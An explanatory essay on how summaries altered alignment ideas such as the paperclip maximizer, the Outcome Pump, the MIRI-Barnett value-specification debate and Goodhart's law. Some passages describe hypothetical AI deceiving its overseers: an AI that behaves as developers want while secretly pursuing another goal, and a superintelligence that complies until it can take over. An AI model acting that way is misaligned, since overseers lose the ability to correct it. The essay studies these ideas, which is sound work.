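# How AI alignment ideas changed when other people summarized them

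## How to tell whether a summary has changed an idea

AI alignment is research on how to get artificial intelligence systems to do what their designers intend. Much of its vocabulary comes from long forum posts and technical papers that many people who use the terms have never read. They learned the ideas from someone else's summary in a newsletter, wiki entry, video or newspaper story. The cases below cover eight such ideas, from a thought experiment about paperclips to a post about misbehaving chatbots, and whether the summaries gave people a wrong belief about what the original author had claimed.

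The *originator* of an idea is the person or group who first set it out under the name it now carries. A *retelling* is any later account of it by someone else. *Fidelity loss* is a difference between the original account and a retelling that would lead a reader to a different belief about what the originator claimed. Brevity alone doesn't count, so a two-line summary can leave out a whole proof without fidelity loss if its readers still know that a proof exists and what it proves.

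### The machine learning behind the cases

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Nobody sets these by hand. Developers choose a *loss*, a formula that scores how badly the network did on an example, and then run *gradient descent*. At each step a program works out, for every parameter, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter went up slightly, and moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

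new value = old value − step size × slope of the loss

The loss falls over very many repetitions. An *objective* is any quantity that training pushes up or down, and a loss is one that it pushes down.

In *reinforcement learning*, the network acts, for instance in a game or maze, and receives a number called the *reward*. Training uses the reward to adjust the parameters so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The network's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its *policy*. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that after training, the network's output depends on whatever its parameters have come to compute and no longer on the training objective.

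That matters for *generalization*, meaning how a network behaves on inputs unlike those it trained on. In a toy example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and it gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might go to a door or to a red object, and we can't tell which in advance from its training score.

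A *language model* is a network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It writes by doing this repeatedly, adding each new piece to the text. A *base model* has been trained only to make these predictions. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. Developers turn it into an assistant by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on narrower material. In fine-tuning from human feedback, people rate or compare the model's replies, a second network usually learns to predict those judgements, and reinforcement learning uses the predictions as reward.

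*Outer alignment* is the question of whether the training objective matches what the designers want. *Inner alignment* is the question of whether the trained system's goal matches the training objective. Suppose the designers of the maze agent want it to find doors and reward it for doing so. Outer alignment holds, but if the agent chases red objects, inner alignment has failed. If the designers had wanted it to find the way out but rewarded it for reaching any door, outer alignment would have failed. Both terms come from Hubinger and colleagues, who define the inner problem more narrowly, applying it only to networks that themselves search among options for those that score well on an internal objective.

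### How the ideas travel

A typical idea starts as a post on LessWrong, an online forum, or on the Alignment Forum, its companion site for technical work. The author sometimes explains the point better in the comments than in the post. Many of the posts are hard to understand. *Call For Distillers*, a LessWrong post asking for people to explain other researchers' work, opens by saying that many technical alignment researchers are "bad-to-mediocre" at writing up their ideas intelligibly. Its author admits to the same difficulty. One of their own posts came out about two months after the rough mathematics was ready because explaining it took that long, and the explanation still wasn't very good.

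A commenter on *Call for Distillers* suggested that people hoping to join the field could start by expanding LessWrong's wiki pages on AI. This is a sensible way to get pages written, but it leaves some of them to the people who know the subject least.

Rohin Shah founded the weekly Alignment Newsletter in 2018, while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley, to summarize new research. Its readership was fairly small. *Alignment newsletter three year retrospective* gives 2,443 subscribers, up from 889 two years earlier, and about 950 opens for a typical issue. By May 2022, the list had passed 2,600, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, also recorded the summaries for Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, so listeners heard Miles reading Shah's summary of a paper.

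Video audiences are far larger. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Austin (2025) estimate that Miles's own channel has had roughly 31.6 million viewer-minutes, assuming people watch a third of each video. Abramovitch asked around fifty people which creators they knew, and reports that all of them named Miles first. To compare channels, Abramovitch and Austin multiplied viewing time by several quality scores, including one for "fidelity of message". A video scores 1/X if an assessor would trade X minutes of it for one minute of an average Miles video. Miles's average is therefore 1 by construction, and the score mixes how well a message gets across with how important the assessor thinks it is. Assessors can also give a score without comparing the video with the text it explains. Michaël Trazzi, one of the creators they assessed, disputed both the viewing figures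 and the weights.

Press coverage can reach even more people, and it tends to leave out the most detail. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, an essay from the effective altruism movement, describes how this happened to "earning to give", the idea of taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the pay. Its proponents had argued for it in a 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page master's thesis, which considered questions such as whether someone else would have filled the job anyway. One resulting headline was "Join Wall Street. Save the world." The proponents were partly responsible, because they gave journalists a simplified version in the hope that reaching more people would be worth some distortion.

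The essay then ranks channels by how much nuance survives in them, with a heated political argument on Twitter near the bottom and a long personal conversation near the top. It supports this order with reasons and examples but no measurements. The ranking is also of limited use for tracing what happened to a particular idea, since a long conversation usually leaves no record to check.

A newer way of explaining terms is partly automatic. *JargonBot Beta Test* describes a LessWrong experiment in which a language model reads an author's saved draft, picks out terms that readers might not know and writes a first explanation of each. Readers see an explanation only if the post's author approves it, but that author may have borrowed the term from somebody else.

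### Distillation

The word "distillers" in the appeal comes from *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017). They use "research debt" for the buildup of results that nobody has properly digested or explained, and "research distillation" for the opposite. Their case for distillation is partly arithmetic. An author explains an idea once, but every reader has to work to understand it. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second saves about 30 hours in total. If N researchers all want to follow one another's work, each has to write one explanation and understand N − 1 others. As N grows, the reading becomes too much and people specialize.

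Olah and Carter also warn that a good explanation often transforms the idea, with new notation or a new abstraction. They think this can take as much understanding as the original discovery did. They conclude that a field can't leave distillation to less skilled non-experts, which is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that newcomers write the wiki.

In the cases below, a *distillation* is a shorter or clearer restatement of a research idea that is meant to keep its content. (In machine learning, the word also has an unrelated meaning, which is training one model to imitate another.) The Alignment Forum's *Distillation & Pedagogy*, a wiki entry that quotes Olah, has a looser definition, "taking a complex subject, and making it easier to understand", which doesn't require the explanation to be accurate.

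If good distillations transform ideas, a change in wording, order or notation is not evidence of loss. Checking for loss requires listing the contents of the original and the summary and comparing them.

### Seven things a retelling can lose

The list below is a working tool for the eight cases and has no published taxonomy behind it. An example makes it easier to follow. The claim here is invented, and so are its author and every retelling in the table:

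> I use "late shortening" for the way a chatbot's replies get shorter as a conversation goes on. I conjecture that chatbots fine-tuned on ratings of single replies will often show gradual late shortening after about fifty turns, because no rater judged a reply that came so late. Sudden shortening after a user complains is a separate matter, and I have no explanation for it. If I am right, developers should show raters longer conversations.

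| What goes missing | Meaning | Invented retelling |
|---|---|---|
| Referent | The thing or event that the originator introduced the term to pick out | "Late shortening is when a chatbot forgets how a conversation began." |
| Mechanism | The causal story the originator gives for why the claim should hold | "Replies shrink after fifty turns because long conversations are expensive to run." |
| Conditions | The circumstances the claim covers | "Chatbots' replies often get shorter as you talk to them." |
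| Strength of claim | How often, how much or how surely | "After fifty turns, chatbots fine-tuned on single replies always give shorter answers." |
| Distinctions between variants | Which of several similar things the claim is about | "Missing late-conversation ratings explain why replies shrink, whether gradually or after a complaint." |
| Status | Whether the originator offered a definition, framework, conjecture, theorem or empirical finding | "Researchers have found that chatbots fine-tuned on single replies often shorten their answers after fifty turns." |
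| Direction of the conclusion | Which way the advice or prediction points | "Developers should therefore show raters shorter conversations." |

A claim's strength is easy to confuse with its status as a conjecture or a finding. A conjecture can be sweeping ("always") and an experimental finding can be modest ("in some models"), so a summary can get the strength right and the status wrong, or the reverse. A lost mechanism is probably the hardest change to notice, because the prediction stays the same. Someone who thinks that running costs shorten the replies expects the same behaviour after fifty turns as the invented author does. They differ only in how they try to fix it, since the first looks for cheaper hardware and the author looks for longer conversations to rate.

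Omissions are harder to judge than substitutions. A summary that leaves out the mechanism contains nothing false about it, but if most readers would guess the same wrong mechanism, the omission has changed what they believe the author claimed and counts as a loss. Deciding this takes judgement, and two careful readers may disagree. The kinds of change also overlap, since leaving the fifty turns out of the invented claim also makes it sound stronger.

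### What counts as evidence

A documented case needs the original text, a dated retelling, and a *correction*, meaning a public statement by the idea's originator that a common account of it is wrong.

To judge a summary, a reader needs the version of the original that existed when the summary appeared, because people edit forum posts and wiki pages for years. For example, successive versions of the EA Forum entry on Shah's newsletter date the same subscriber figure, over 2,600, to March 2022 and to May 2022. A writer also can't have misread a clarification published after the summary.

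Only a statement from the idea's originator counts as a correction. Other people often complain that everyone has misunderstood an idea, and they may well be right, but their complaint is one more reading of the text. Comment threads need particular care because stored copies often leave out the commenters' names, so a stranger's confident reply can look just like the author's. If you can't find a correction from the originator, the summary and the original may still differ plainly, but that difference is then the only evidence that the idea changed.

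An originator's correction doesn't settle whether a summary changed the idea, because originators remember what they meant, which is sometimes clearer than what they wrote. If the correction rules out a reading that the original wording suggested, the summary may have reported the text faithfully, and the original may have been unclear.

A later account can differ from the original without any loss, most plainly when it openly disagrees. *Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong* challenges the fidelity essay's model, drawing on more than six years' experience of using social media for political and social campaigns. Its title makes the disagreement clear, so nobody will mistake its conclusions for those of the earlier essay. A critic can still misstate the view they reject, and that misstatement is a loss whether or not the objection is sound.

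An idea may also differ between two texts because a writer deliberately redefined it. Earlier writers had discussed "optimization daemons", a term that grew out of conversations about humans and evolution. Hubinger and colleagues replaced that framework with their own vocabulary, explaining in a footnote that they found it potentially misleading and its associations too human. A later writer would misrepresent the earlier work by attributing the new meaning to the people who used the old term.

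The person who proposed an idea may also change their mind. Suppose the invented author runs an experiment two years later, finds late shortening in chatbots whose raters did see long conversations, and announces that the raters didn't cause it. Earlier summaries that blamed the ratings now contradict the author, but they were accurate when published. The announcement retracts the original claim. It would be a correction of the summaries only if the author had never blamed the ratings, which readers can check in the original text.

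## Two early thought experiments about paperclips and wishes, 2003 to 2023

The *paperclip maximizer* is an imaginary AI that destroys humanity while pursuing its goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Two people wrote about such an AI in 2003, and their accounts differ enough that readers of a later summary need to know which one it was based on.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentioned paperclip-making AIs on 11 March 2003 on the Extropians mailing list, where people discussed future technology. He was explaining why hostile AIs disturbed him. Of the qualities under discussion, he expected them to have only "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". This is the earliest public use of the example anyone has found. The passing remark doesn't explain how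 an AI would come to have this goal.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, presented a fuller version at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August. His subject was *superintelligence*, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) first uses paperclips to argue that an artificial mind needn't have human motives. It might be content to serve humanity, or its sole goal might be something "completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible. He returns to the example when he discusses risks. A well-meaning team of programmers building a superintelligence might "make a big mistake in designing its goal system", and it might then turn first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

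Bostrom argued that such an AI wouldn't later change its goal. If its top goal is X, and it can see that changing itself to want Y would make X less likely, it has every reason to keep wanting X. He considered this good news for anyone who managed to build a friendly AI, and he recommended giving a superintelligence one explicit top goal so that the argument would apply.

### From an arbitrary goal to an order

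In the popular version, somebody at a paperclip factory tells an AI to make paperclips, and the AI obeys too literally and uses up the planet, people included. Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* came close to this version on 1 February 2022. The article credited Bostrom and described an advanced AI "tasked with manufacturing paperclips". It said the AI would try to turn all matter into paperclips or machines for making them, unless somebody had programmed it to value human life.

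The popular version is fairly close to Bostrom's paper. He writes about manufacturing and a mistake by people who meant well, and soon afterwards warns that we should be careful what we wish for. But in his paper the AI builds the factories at the end, and nobody asks for paperclips. The popular version makes the danger seem to come from a careless order, so a better order ("make 500 paperclips, then stop") might avoid it. Bostrom's first point, that a superintelligence could have any goal at all, doesn't depend on anybody giving an order.

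Yudkowsky objected to the popular version on Twitter in December 2018. He wrote that the original idea was an "utter alignment failure", in which a superintelligence ends up with a *utility function* (a rule that scores possible outcomes) that looks random to us. The things that happen to score highest per gram of matter are tiny molecular structures shaped like paperclips, though nobody ever wanted paperclips. They are tiny because an AI that gets a point for every copy of a pattern does best with the smallest copies that count.

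He has also contrasted his intended meaning with the misunderstanding. He says he meant that a superintelligence may most prefer an outcome we would find almost worthless, however broad-minded we were. In the misunderstood version, the first advanced AI appears in a paperclip factory and makes paperclips as people intended, but too many of them, because AIs mechanically carry out orders.

Editors of the Alignment Forum's wiki then rewrote its entry. An older version, LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, included the words "First described by Bostrom (2003)". By 5 April 2023, the entry had become Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. According to the Alignment Forum revision history, Raymond Arnold made the change in two steps. He first replaced the credit to Bostrom with "conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom (circa 2003)" and added a historical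 note that the originally intended lesson was "inner alignment failure". In his next revision, he credited only Yudkowsky's mailing-list message and introduced the claim about the lesson with "Yudkowsky has since stated". This last change is an improvement because it makes clear that the claim is Yudkowsky's later recollection.

| Account | Where the goal comes from | What the AI makes |
|---|---|---|
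| Yudkowsky, March 2003 | No explanation | Paperclips, without limit |
| Bostrom, 2003 | Arbitrary in one passage, a programming mistake in another | Paperclips, and factories for them across space |
| Popular version | An order to make paperclips | Paperclips |
| Yudkowsky, December 2018 | "Utter alignment failure", with no further cause | Tiny molecular shapes |
| Alignment Forum wiki, 2023 | The AI's "internal processes", after people gave it some other goal | Paperclip-shaped molecular squiggles |

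The wiki's account of the correction is more specific than the tweet. The term "inner alignment" dates from 2019, so nobody could have used it to state a lesson in 2003, although somebody could have had the idea. Yudkowsky doesn't say in the tweet whether programmers wrote the goal down badly or it emerged during training, and either kind of goal could look random to us. Unless he specified which elsewhere, the wiki's editors added a mechanism that he had left out.

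They also left most of the old entry in place. In October 2025, it still opened with molecular squiggles and then described an AI that improves itself to make more paperclips. It also kept Bostrom's phrase about turning the earth and space into "paperclip manufacturing facilities" and the conclusion that a safe AI would need human values, or the goal of inferring them, programmed into it. The page was renamed to keep readers from coming away with the popular version, but someone who skips the historical note could easily still do so.

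### Whose idea it was

Whether the popular version distorts the original depends on who came up with the example first, and the evidence doesn't settle that. Yudkowsky's message came out more than four months before the conference, but people write conference papers months ahead, so Bostrom may have had the example first. Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky for two other things but cites nobody for the paperclips. Yudkowsky said on Sam Harris's podcast in February 2018 that, as far as he knew, the idea was his. In February 2023, he offered $200 to anyone who could find an earlier message in which he had described an AI whose utility function is best satisfied by tiny paperclip-shaped molecules, and nobody appears to have claimed the money. An AI-assisted search of the Extropians archive and of SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky founded, found nothing earlier than March 2003.

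If the paperclip idea was Bostrom's, the popular version is a slightly embellished summary of a published paper, and Yudkowsky's tweet doesn't correct it, because he would be describing a different idea that also involves paperclips. If the idea was Yudkowsky's, most retellings have lost both what he meant by paperclips (molecules, not stationery) and the mechanism. But his only text from that time includes neither and uses the word "manufacturing", so readers couldn't have got the molecular version from it.

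In 2016, Yudkowsky's paperclip example still didn't make clear where the AI's goal came from. In a blog reply to Yudkowsky, the economist Caplan (2016) quotes a list of propositions that Yudkowsky had challenged him to deny. One is that an AI needn't hate you to harm you, since a paperclip maximizer would have a use for your atoms. This fits an order, a programming mistake or a random goal equally well. The example is mainly meant to show that an indifferent AI can kill people, which doesn't depend on the source of its goal. But anyone trying to prevent the disaster needs to know the source, because rewording an order won't help if nobody can give the AI a chosen goal in the first place.

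I think it is safest to say that the thought experiment has two versions, the better-known one that Bostrom published and another that Yudkowsky later described.

### The Outcome Pump

No one disputes that Yudkowsky devised the second thought experiment. His 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If you set it to accept only heads and toss a coin, you'll see heads.

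It can also favour some outcomes over others, through a "future function" that gives every outcome its own probability of a reset. In effect:

new odds of an outcome = old odds × (chance of no reset if it happens ÷ chance of no reset if it doesn't)

Suppose heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time. If the coin is fair, the odds of ending up with tails are then 99 to 1. To get as much money as possible out of a machine that pays out unknown amounts, you would give larger sums a slightly lower reset probability. In Yudkowsky's example, the reset probability is 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100, which makes the larger payment ten times as likely to avoid a reset.

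Now your mother is in a burning building and you can't go in, because you use a wheelchair. The Pump doesn't take instructions in English, but it has a scanner, so you hold up her photograph and set the future function to favour outcomes in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body far from the centre. The Pump also has a regret button, and it makes futures in which you press the button much less likely, but a falling beam kills you before you can press it.

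If you forbid explosions, your mother might still fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Each condition you add leaves other bad outcomes possible, and you keep finding more things you care about. You want her alive, unburned and not traumatized. You would let the family dog die to save her, but you'd rather save both. Yudkowsky asks whether you would sacrifice a convicted murderer, or every copy of a piece by Bach, to save her. He concludes that no safe wish is smaller than "an entire human morality".

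That conclusion is about how much information it takes to specify a person's judgements. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of something is the length of the shortest program that would produce it, and Yudkowsky claims that for those judgements this length is finite but large. "Get her away from the building" is a very short description, so it has to leave out nearly all of them. The Pump delivers exactly what the user entered, without understanding or misunderstanding it.

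Retellings soon applied the Outcome Pump to AI. *Value is complex and fragile*, a 2012 introduction to the subject, tells readers to picture an advanced AI as an Outcome Pump rather than a super-butler. It explains that a mind built differently from ours "wouldn't know what not to do". The 2007 essay makes no such claim about knowledge. Rational Animations' film *The hidden complexity of wishes*, released on YouTube on 27 September 2023, stays closer to the essay. A description of the film says it is about the difficulty of *specifying* our values to a powerful optimizer.

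### Barnett's argument

On 5 October 2023, Matthew Barnett published a post about what MIRI had and hadn't claimed. GPT-4, a language model OpenAI had released that March, could answer ordinary moral questions sensibly and usually did what people meant. Some people thought this should make MIRI more optimistic. MIRI's staff replied that they had expected it to be hard to make AI care about human values, but had never expected AI to have trouble understanding them.

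Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, also concluded that MIRI should probably become more optimistic, although he agreed that it had never thought getting an AI to understand human values was the problem. He separated understanding from *value identification*, which means having an explicit function that rates how good any outcome is. A cook may know what you like, but that doesn't help you plan a menu unless the cook will tell you how much you'd enjoy any dish you name. Even a cook who answers accurately may not care whether you enjoy your dinner. Barnett argued that MIRI had said it would be hard to get honest answers from an AI, as well as to make it care. GPT-4 was now giving answers about as good as an average person's, so he thought this part of the problem looked easier than MIRI had portrayed it.

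Barnett's evidence is mostly quotation. In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky asked why we should expect alignment to be hard, then told a fable in which programmers give an AI the wrong utility function. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in a 2016 paper that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In 2017, Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse has a magic broom fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called it a fairly realistic depiction of AI and said the first difficulty was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. He then divided the critical work into designing a process for learning values and connecting the AI properly to the result. Barnett takes this as evidence that MIRI saw two hard problems.

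Barnett also cites the wishes essay, in which Yudkowsky wrote that a finite message could describe "all the judgments you would make". Barnett infers that the standard is an ordinary person's judgement, and that MIRI therefore can't now dismiss GPT-4's answers as merely human-level.

The weakest item is in Barnett's footnotes. In 2010, someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky replied "Well said." Barnett suggests that MIRI expected AI to master language only just before it became overwhelmingly powerful, too late for anyone to use that ability for alignment. That expectation could explain why the machines in the early stories are so literal-minded. But as a commenter pointed out, the 2010 exchange was about how quickly one ability would follow the other. We can't infer from it which part of alignment Yudkowsky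 thought was hard.

### The replies

Yudkowsky answered that he had "never since 1996" thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He said anyone whose close reading of his work suggested otherwise had "arrived at a contradiction" and should start again. He wrote that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into its predictions, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences. In his view, the complexity of wishes matters because it increases how much has to go into the preferences, by a method nobody has made reliable. He compared good prediction to low-friction ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which are useful parts but don't solve the main problem.

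Barnett replied, correctly, that he had never attributed the view about understanding to anyone, and quoted the sentences in which he had rejected it. A notice was later added to the top of his post asking readers above all not to conclude that MIRI thought AIs wouldn't understand human values. When a commenter guessed that his claim was about an "externally usable, explicit" value function, Barnett said this was reasonably accurate.

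Soares wrote that he could only partly see how Barnett's argument worked unless Soares had once believed that understanding ethics was a hard part of alignment, and both men denied that he had. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, thought Barnett was building a lot on thin evidence while discounting what Soares and Yudkowsky had repeatedly told him. Bensinger had worked with them for ten years and vouched for their account. He also explained that the cauldron example was about how hard it is to express even a small task as a ranking of all possible outcomes that an AI could pursue to the limit without doing serious damage. It was not about an AI misunderstanding "fill". He conceded that MIRI "should have been more explicit about the importance of inner alignment".

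Other commenters argued about whether usable answers help. One compared asking GPT-4 what is good to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever picks up. You can also describe that procedure very briefly, but nobody thinks it solves alignment. Someone objected that a person on the phone is slow and doesn't know the situation, whereas a language model could be part of the AI itself and have access to everything the AI is considering.

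In a longer exchange, commenters discussed why preferences should be harder to instil than knowledge. One, defending MIRI's position, said that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because poor reasoning in one subject tends to cause mistakes in others, whereas an AI that cares less about people needn't be any worse at astrophysics. A user called 1a3orn replied that developers choose the training signal, so they can penalize bad behaviour as consistently as factual errors. The defender answered with the example of an AI that developers train to maximize diamonds but that wants to calculate digits of pi. If it believes that producing diamonds now will help it calculate more digits later, it behaves just as the developers want, and training has nothing to correct. 1a3orn wasn't convinced, and thought a system would acquire only the wants that its training had reinforced.

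Part of the disagreement comes from the word "values". Another commenter suggested that Barnett meant what people tell you when you ask them, while MIRI meant what people would want after much longer and better reflection. GPT-4 can supply the first kind, but that doesn't settle whether it is anywhere near the second. The wishes essay, which uses a mother and a family dog as examples, reads more naturally as being about the first.

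I don't think the early texts support the claim that a superintelligence would fail to understand us, and Barnett never said they did. They do support his claim that MIRI thought specifying human values would be hard. We can't tell from them whether GPT-4's answers count as the specification MIRI had in mind, because MIRI's writers often discussed the function representing human values together with the AI that would optimize it.

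### Corrections made years later

Yudkowsky's tweet came fifteen years after the paperclip thought experiment, and his denial came sixteen years after the one about wishes, so his memory of them may be unreliable. By 2023 he also had a stake in how the early texts were read, because GPT-4 would have been strong evidence against them if they had predicted that AI wouldn't understand human values. Texts dated to the years in between are better evidence than anyone's recollection.

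Some evidence exists for the wishes essay. In a passage that Barnett quotes from the 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, Bensinger wrote that the programmers' imperfect understanding would keep driving a superintelligence "long after it's become smart enough to fully understand our values". MIRI's 2017 research agenda similarly argues that building a system that can work out the intended goal isn't enough, since people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't give up contraception. Bostrom had already suggested in 2003 that we might ask a superintelligence to help determine the real intention behind our requests. The distinction between knowing and caring is therefore much older than GPT-4. Bensinger's passage also supports Barnett, because the problem it describes begins with programmers who can't write the right function. No comparable evidence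 from before 2018 has turned up for the molecular paperclips.

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the wishes essay, complaining that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he and MIRI had expected superintelligences to have difficulty understanding or predicting human values. He writes that the example isn't about an AI and that the point is the algorithmic complexity of human values, which matters for what an AI would have to want. The essay's text supports him on both points. He doesn't name anyone or address Barnett's narrower claim about specification. The note came seven months after Barnett's post and twelve years after *Value is complex and fragile*.

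## Goodhart's law and its four variants, from 1975

Goodhart's law is a warning about managing something through a number that stands in for it. AI researchers use it to explain why a system trained to raise a score can stop doing what the score was supposed to measure. The idea came from central banking in 1975, 28 years before the paperclip maximizer. Most people know it in words that Goodhart didn't write.

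In the early 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for something easier to control, the money supply. Each tended to choose the measure of it that had so far tracked the country's total income most closely. By 1975, many of these relationships between money and income had broken down. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, noticed that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, he proposed "Goodhart's Law", which holds that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when people try to use it to control something.

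In a first-person account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He attributes the pattern to incentives. People subject to a policy change their behaviour to meet the target, and the authorities may change theirs so they can claim success. Commercial banks, for instance, created new instruments that the official measure of money didn't count. In an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart later said that he is better known for the line than for "maybe hundreds of more serious academic articles".

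The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about the auditing of British universities. She was condensing Keith Hoskin's retelling, and she credits him. A year earlier, in a book on accountability, Hoskin had written that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure" and had called this Goodhart's law. Strathern's example is that the more everyone expects students to get an upper-second-class degree, the less that result distinguishes one student from another.

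Goodhart's sentence is about a relationship between two quantities, such as the money supply and national income. The slogan mentions only the measure, so it seems to apply to every target. In *goodhart as epistemologist*, the writer Dan Davies gives two examples of targets that remain good measures. A thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature, which doesn't make temperature a worse measure. The number of smallpox infections stays a good guide to whether you are eliminating smallpox. In both cases the target is the thing you care about, so there is no relationship to collapse. Davies concludes that policymakers should target what they care about instead of something they believe to be related to it, as central banks did when they more or less gave up intermediate targets and aimed at inflation directly. Someone who knows only the slogan could easily conclude that setting targets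 is a mistake. The slogan is also more absolute than Goodhart's sentence, with "ceases" in place of "will tend to collapse".

Goodhart seems to accept Strathern's broader version, writing that she "restated the same concept". But a reader still can't tell from the slogan that the thermostat is safe.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

On 30 December 2017, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, published *Goodhart Taxonomy* on LessWrong. He quoted the 1975 sentence and argued that it covers at least four mechanisms. Each involves a goal and a *proxy*, a number that has so far correlated with the goal and that somebody now tries to raise.

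*Regressional Goodhart* happens because a high score on the proxy is partly luck, so selecting for the proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but in Garrabrant's example the best player is only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. Garrabrant considers this by far the most benign variant and also the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever the proxy and the goal aren't exactly the same. He advises choosing the top scorer anyway, while expecting a worse result than the score alone would suggest, and finding a proxy that matches the goal more closely.

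In *extremal Goodhart*, a relationship that holds for ordinary values breaks down at extreme ones. One example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, who needed leg braces to walk. Garrabrant also gives a mathematical example, in which proxy and goal are the two coordinates of a cloud of points. High values of one tend to go with high values of the other, and no point can lie outside a large circle around the middle. If you sample a few points and keep the one with the highest proxy value, it will probably have a high goal value too. But if you sample enough points, the one you keep will be at the far edge of the circle, where the goal value is only average. The remedy is to stop short of the extreme. One method is *quantilization*, picking at random among fairly high-scoring options instead of taking the best. Another is *regularization*, a penalty that keeps a system close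 to simple or familiar behaviour.

In *causal Goodhart*, somebody changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. A person who wants to be taller might notice that good basketball players are tall and start practising basketball. This won't make them grow, because height helps people play well and not the other way round. The remedy is to check that the proxy causes the goal before changing it, or to choose among things as they are. For example, someone looking for a tall person could sensibly search among basketball players.

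*Adversarial Goodhart* happens when another agent with a different goal learns which proxy you use and games it. For example, aspiring professional basketball players might lie about their height. Garrabrant includes here a superintelligent AI that does what people want only until it has the power to take over. Others have described mesa-optimization, in which a trained network pursues a goal of its own, as a form of Goodhart's law. Garrabrant has the least to offer against this variant. He suggests keeping the proxy secret, which may work on employees but probably not on a superintelligence. His other idea, which he says is not a good plan but "just all I have", is to choose a proxy so simple, and pursue it so hard, that an adversary has almost no influence over the result.

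David Manheim then helped Garrabrant turn the post into a paper, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2018). In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, caused by optimization. This definition restores the second quantity that the slogan had dropped. They also divide the variants further. A relationship can fail at the extremes because the model of it was too simple, or because different rules apply there. Wind gauges, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. Causal failures can come from intervening on something that influences both proxy and goal, on a step between them, or on the proxy alone.

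The variant also depends on whether the person who intervenes is the one relying on the measure. Altering grades is causal Goodhart if the teacher who alters them is relying on them, but adversarial Goodhart if the school uses them to judge the teacher. Manheim and Garrabrant add a case in which the person in charge creates the adversary by offering an incentive. In colonial India, the authorities supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

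The taxonomy is much broader than what Goodhart was talking about. Garrabrant calls the adversarial mechanism the main one behind the original law, and Manheim and Garrabrant state in a footnote that their categories "do not match what was originally discussed". *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional variant in particular doesn't feel like something the 1975 law was about. This is fair, because luck inflates a top score even if nobody reacts to being measured. But the taxonomy doesn't misrepresent Goodhart, because Manheim and Garrabrant disclose the redefinition in their footnote.

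### How much a high score is worth

The regressional variant is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose the proxy is the true value plus an error, the two are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero. *Variance* measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. Then:

expected true value = score × variance of true value ÷ (variance of true value + variance of error)

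If both variances are 1, a score of 4 implies an expected true value of 4 × 1 ÷ 2 = 2, so half of the score is luck. If the error variance is 4, the same score implies only 4 × 1 ÷ 5 = 0.8. The expected true value still rises with the score, so Garrabrant recommends choosing the top scorer.

He also suggests using a second proxy with an independent error. If you select someone who scored 4 in the first case and measure them again, the second score will be 2 on average and is an unbiased estimate of the true value. You can also average two measurements before selecting, which halves the error variance. An average score of 4 then implies a true value of about 2.7.

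The results change if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. The last row below uses the Cauchy distribution for the error, which looks like a bell curve but has tails so heavy that its variance isn't finite. The true value is normal with variance 1 in every row.

| Type of error | Expected true value at score 4 | At score 10 | At score 20 |
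|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Normal, variance 4 | 0.8 | 2 | 4 |
| Cauchy | about 0.6 | about 0.2 | about 0.1 |

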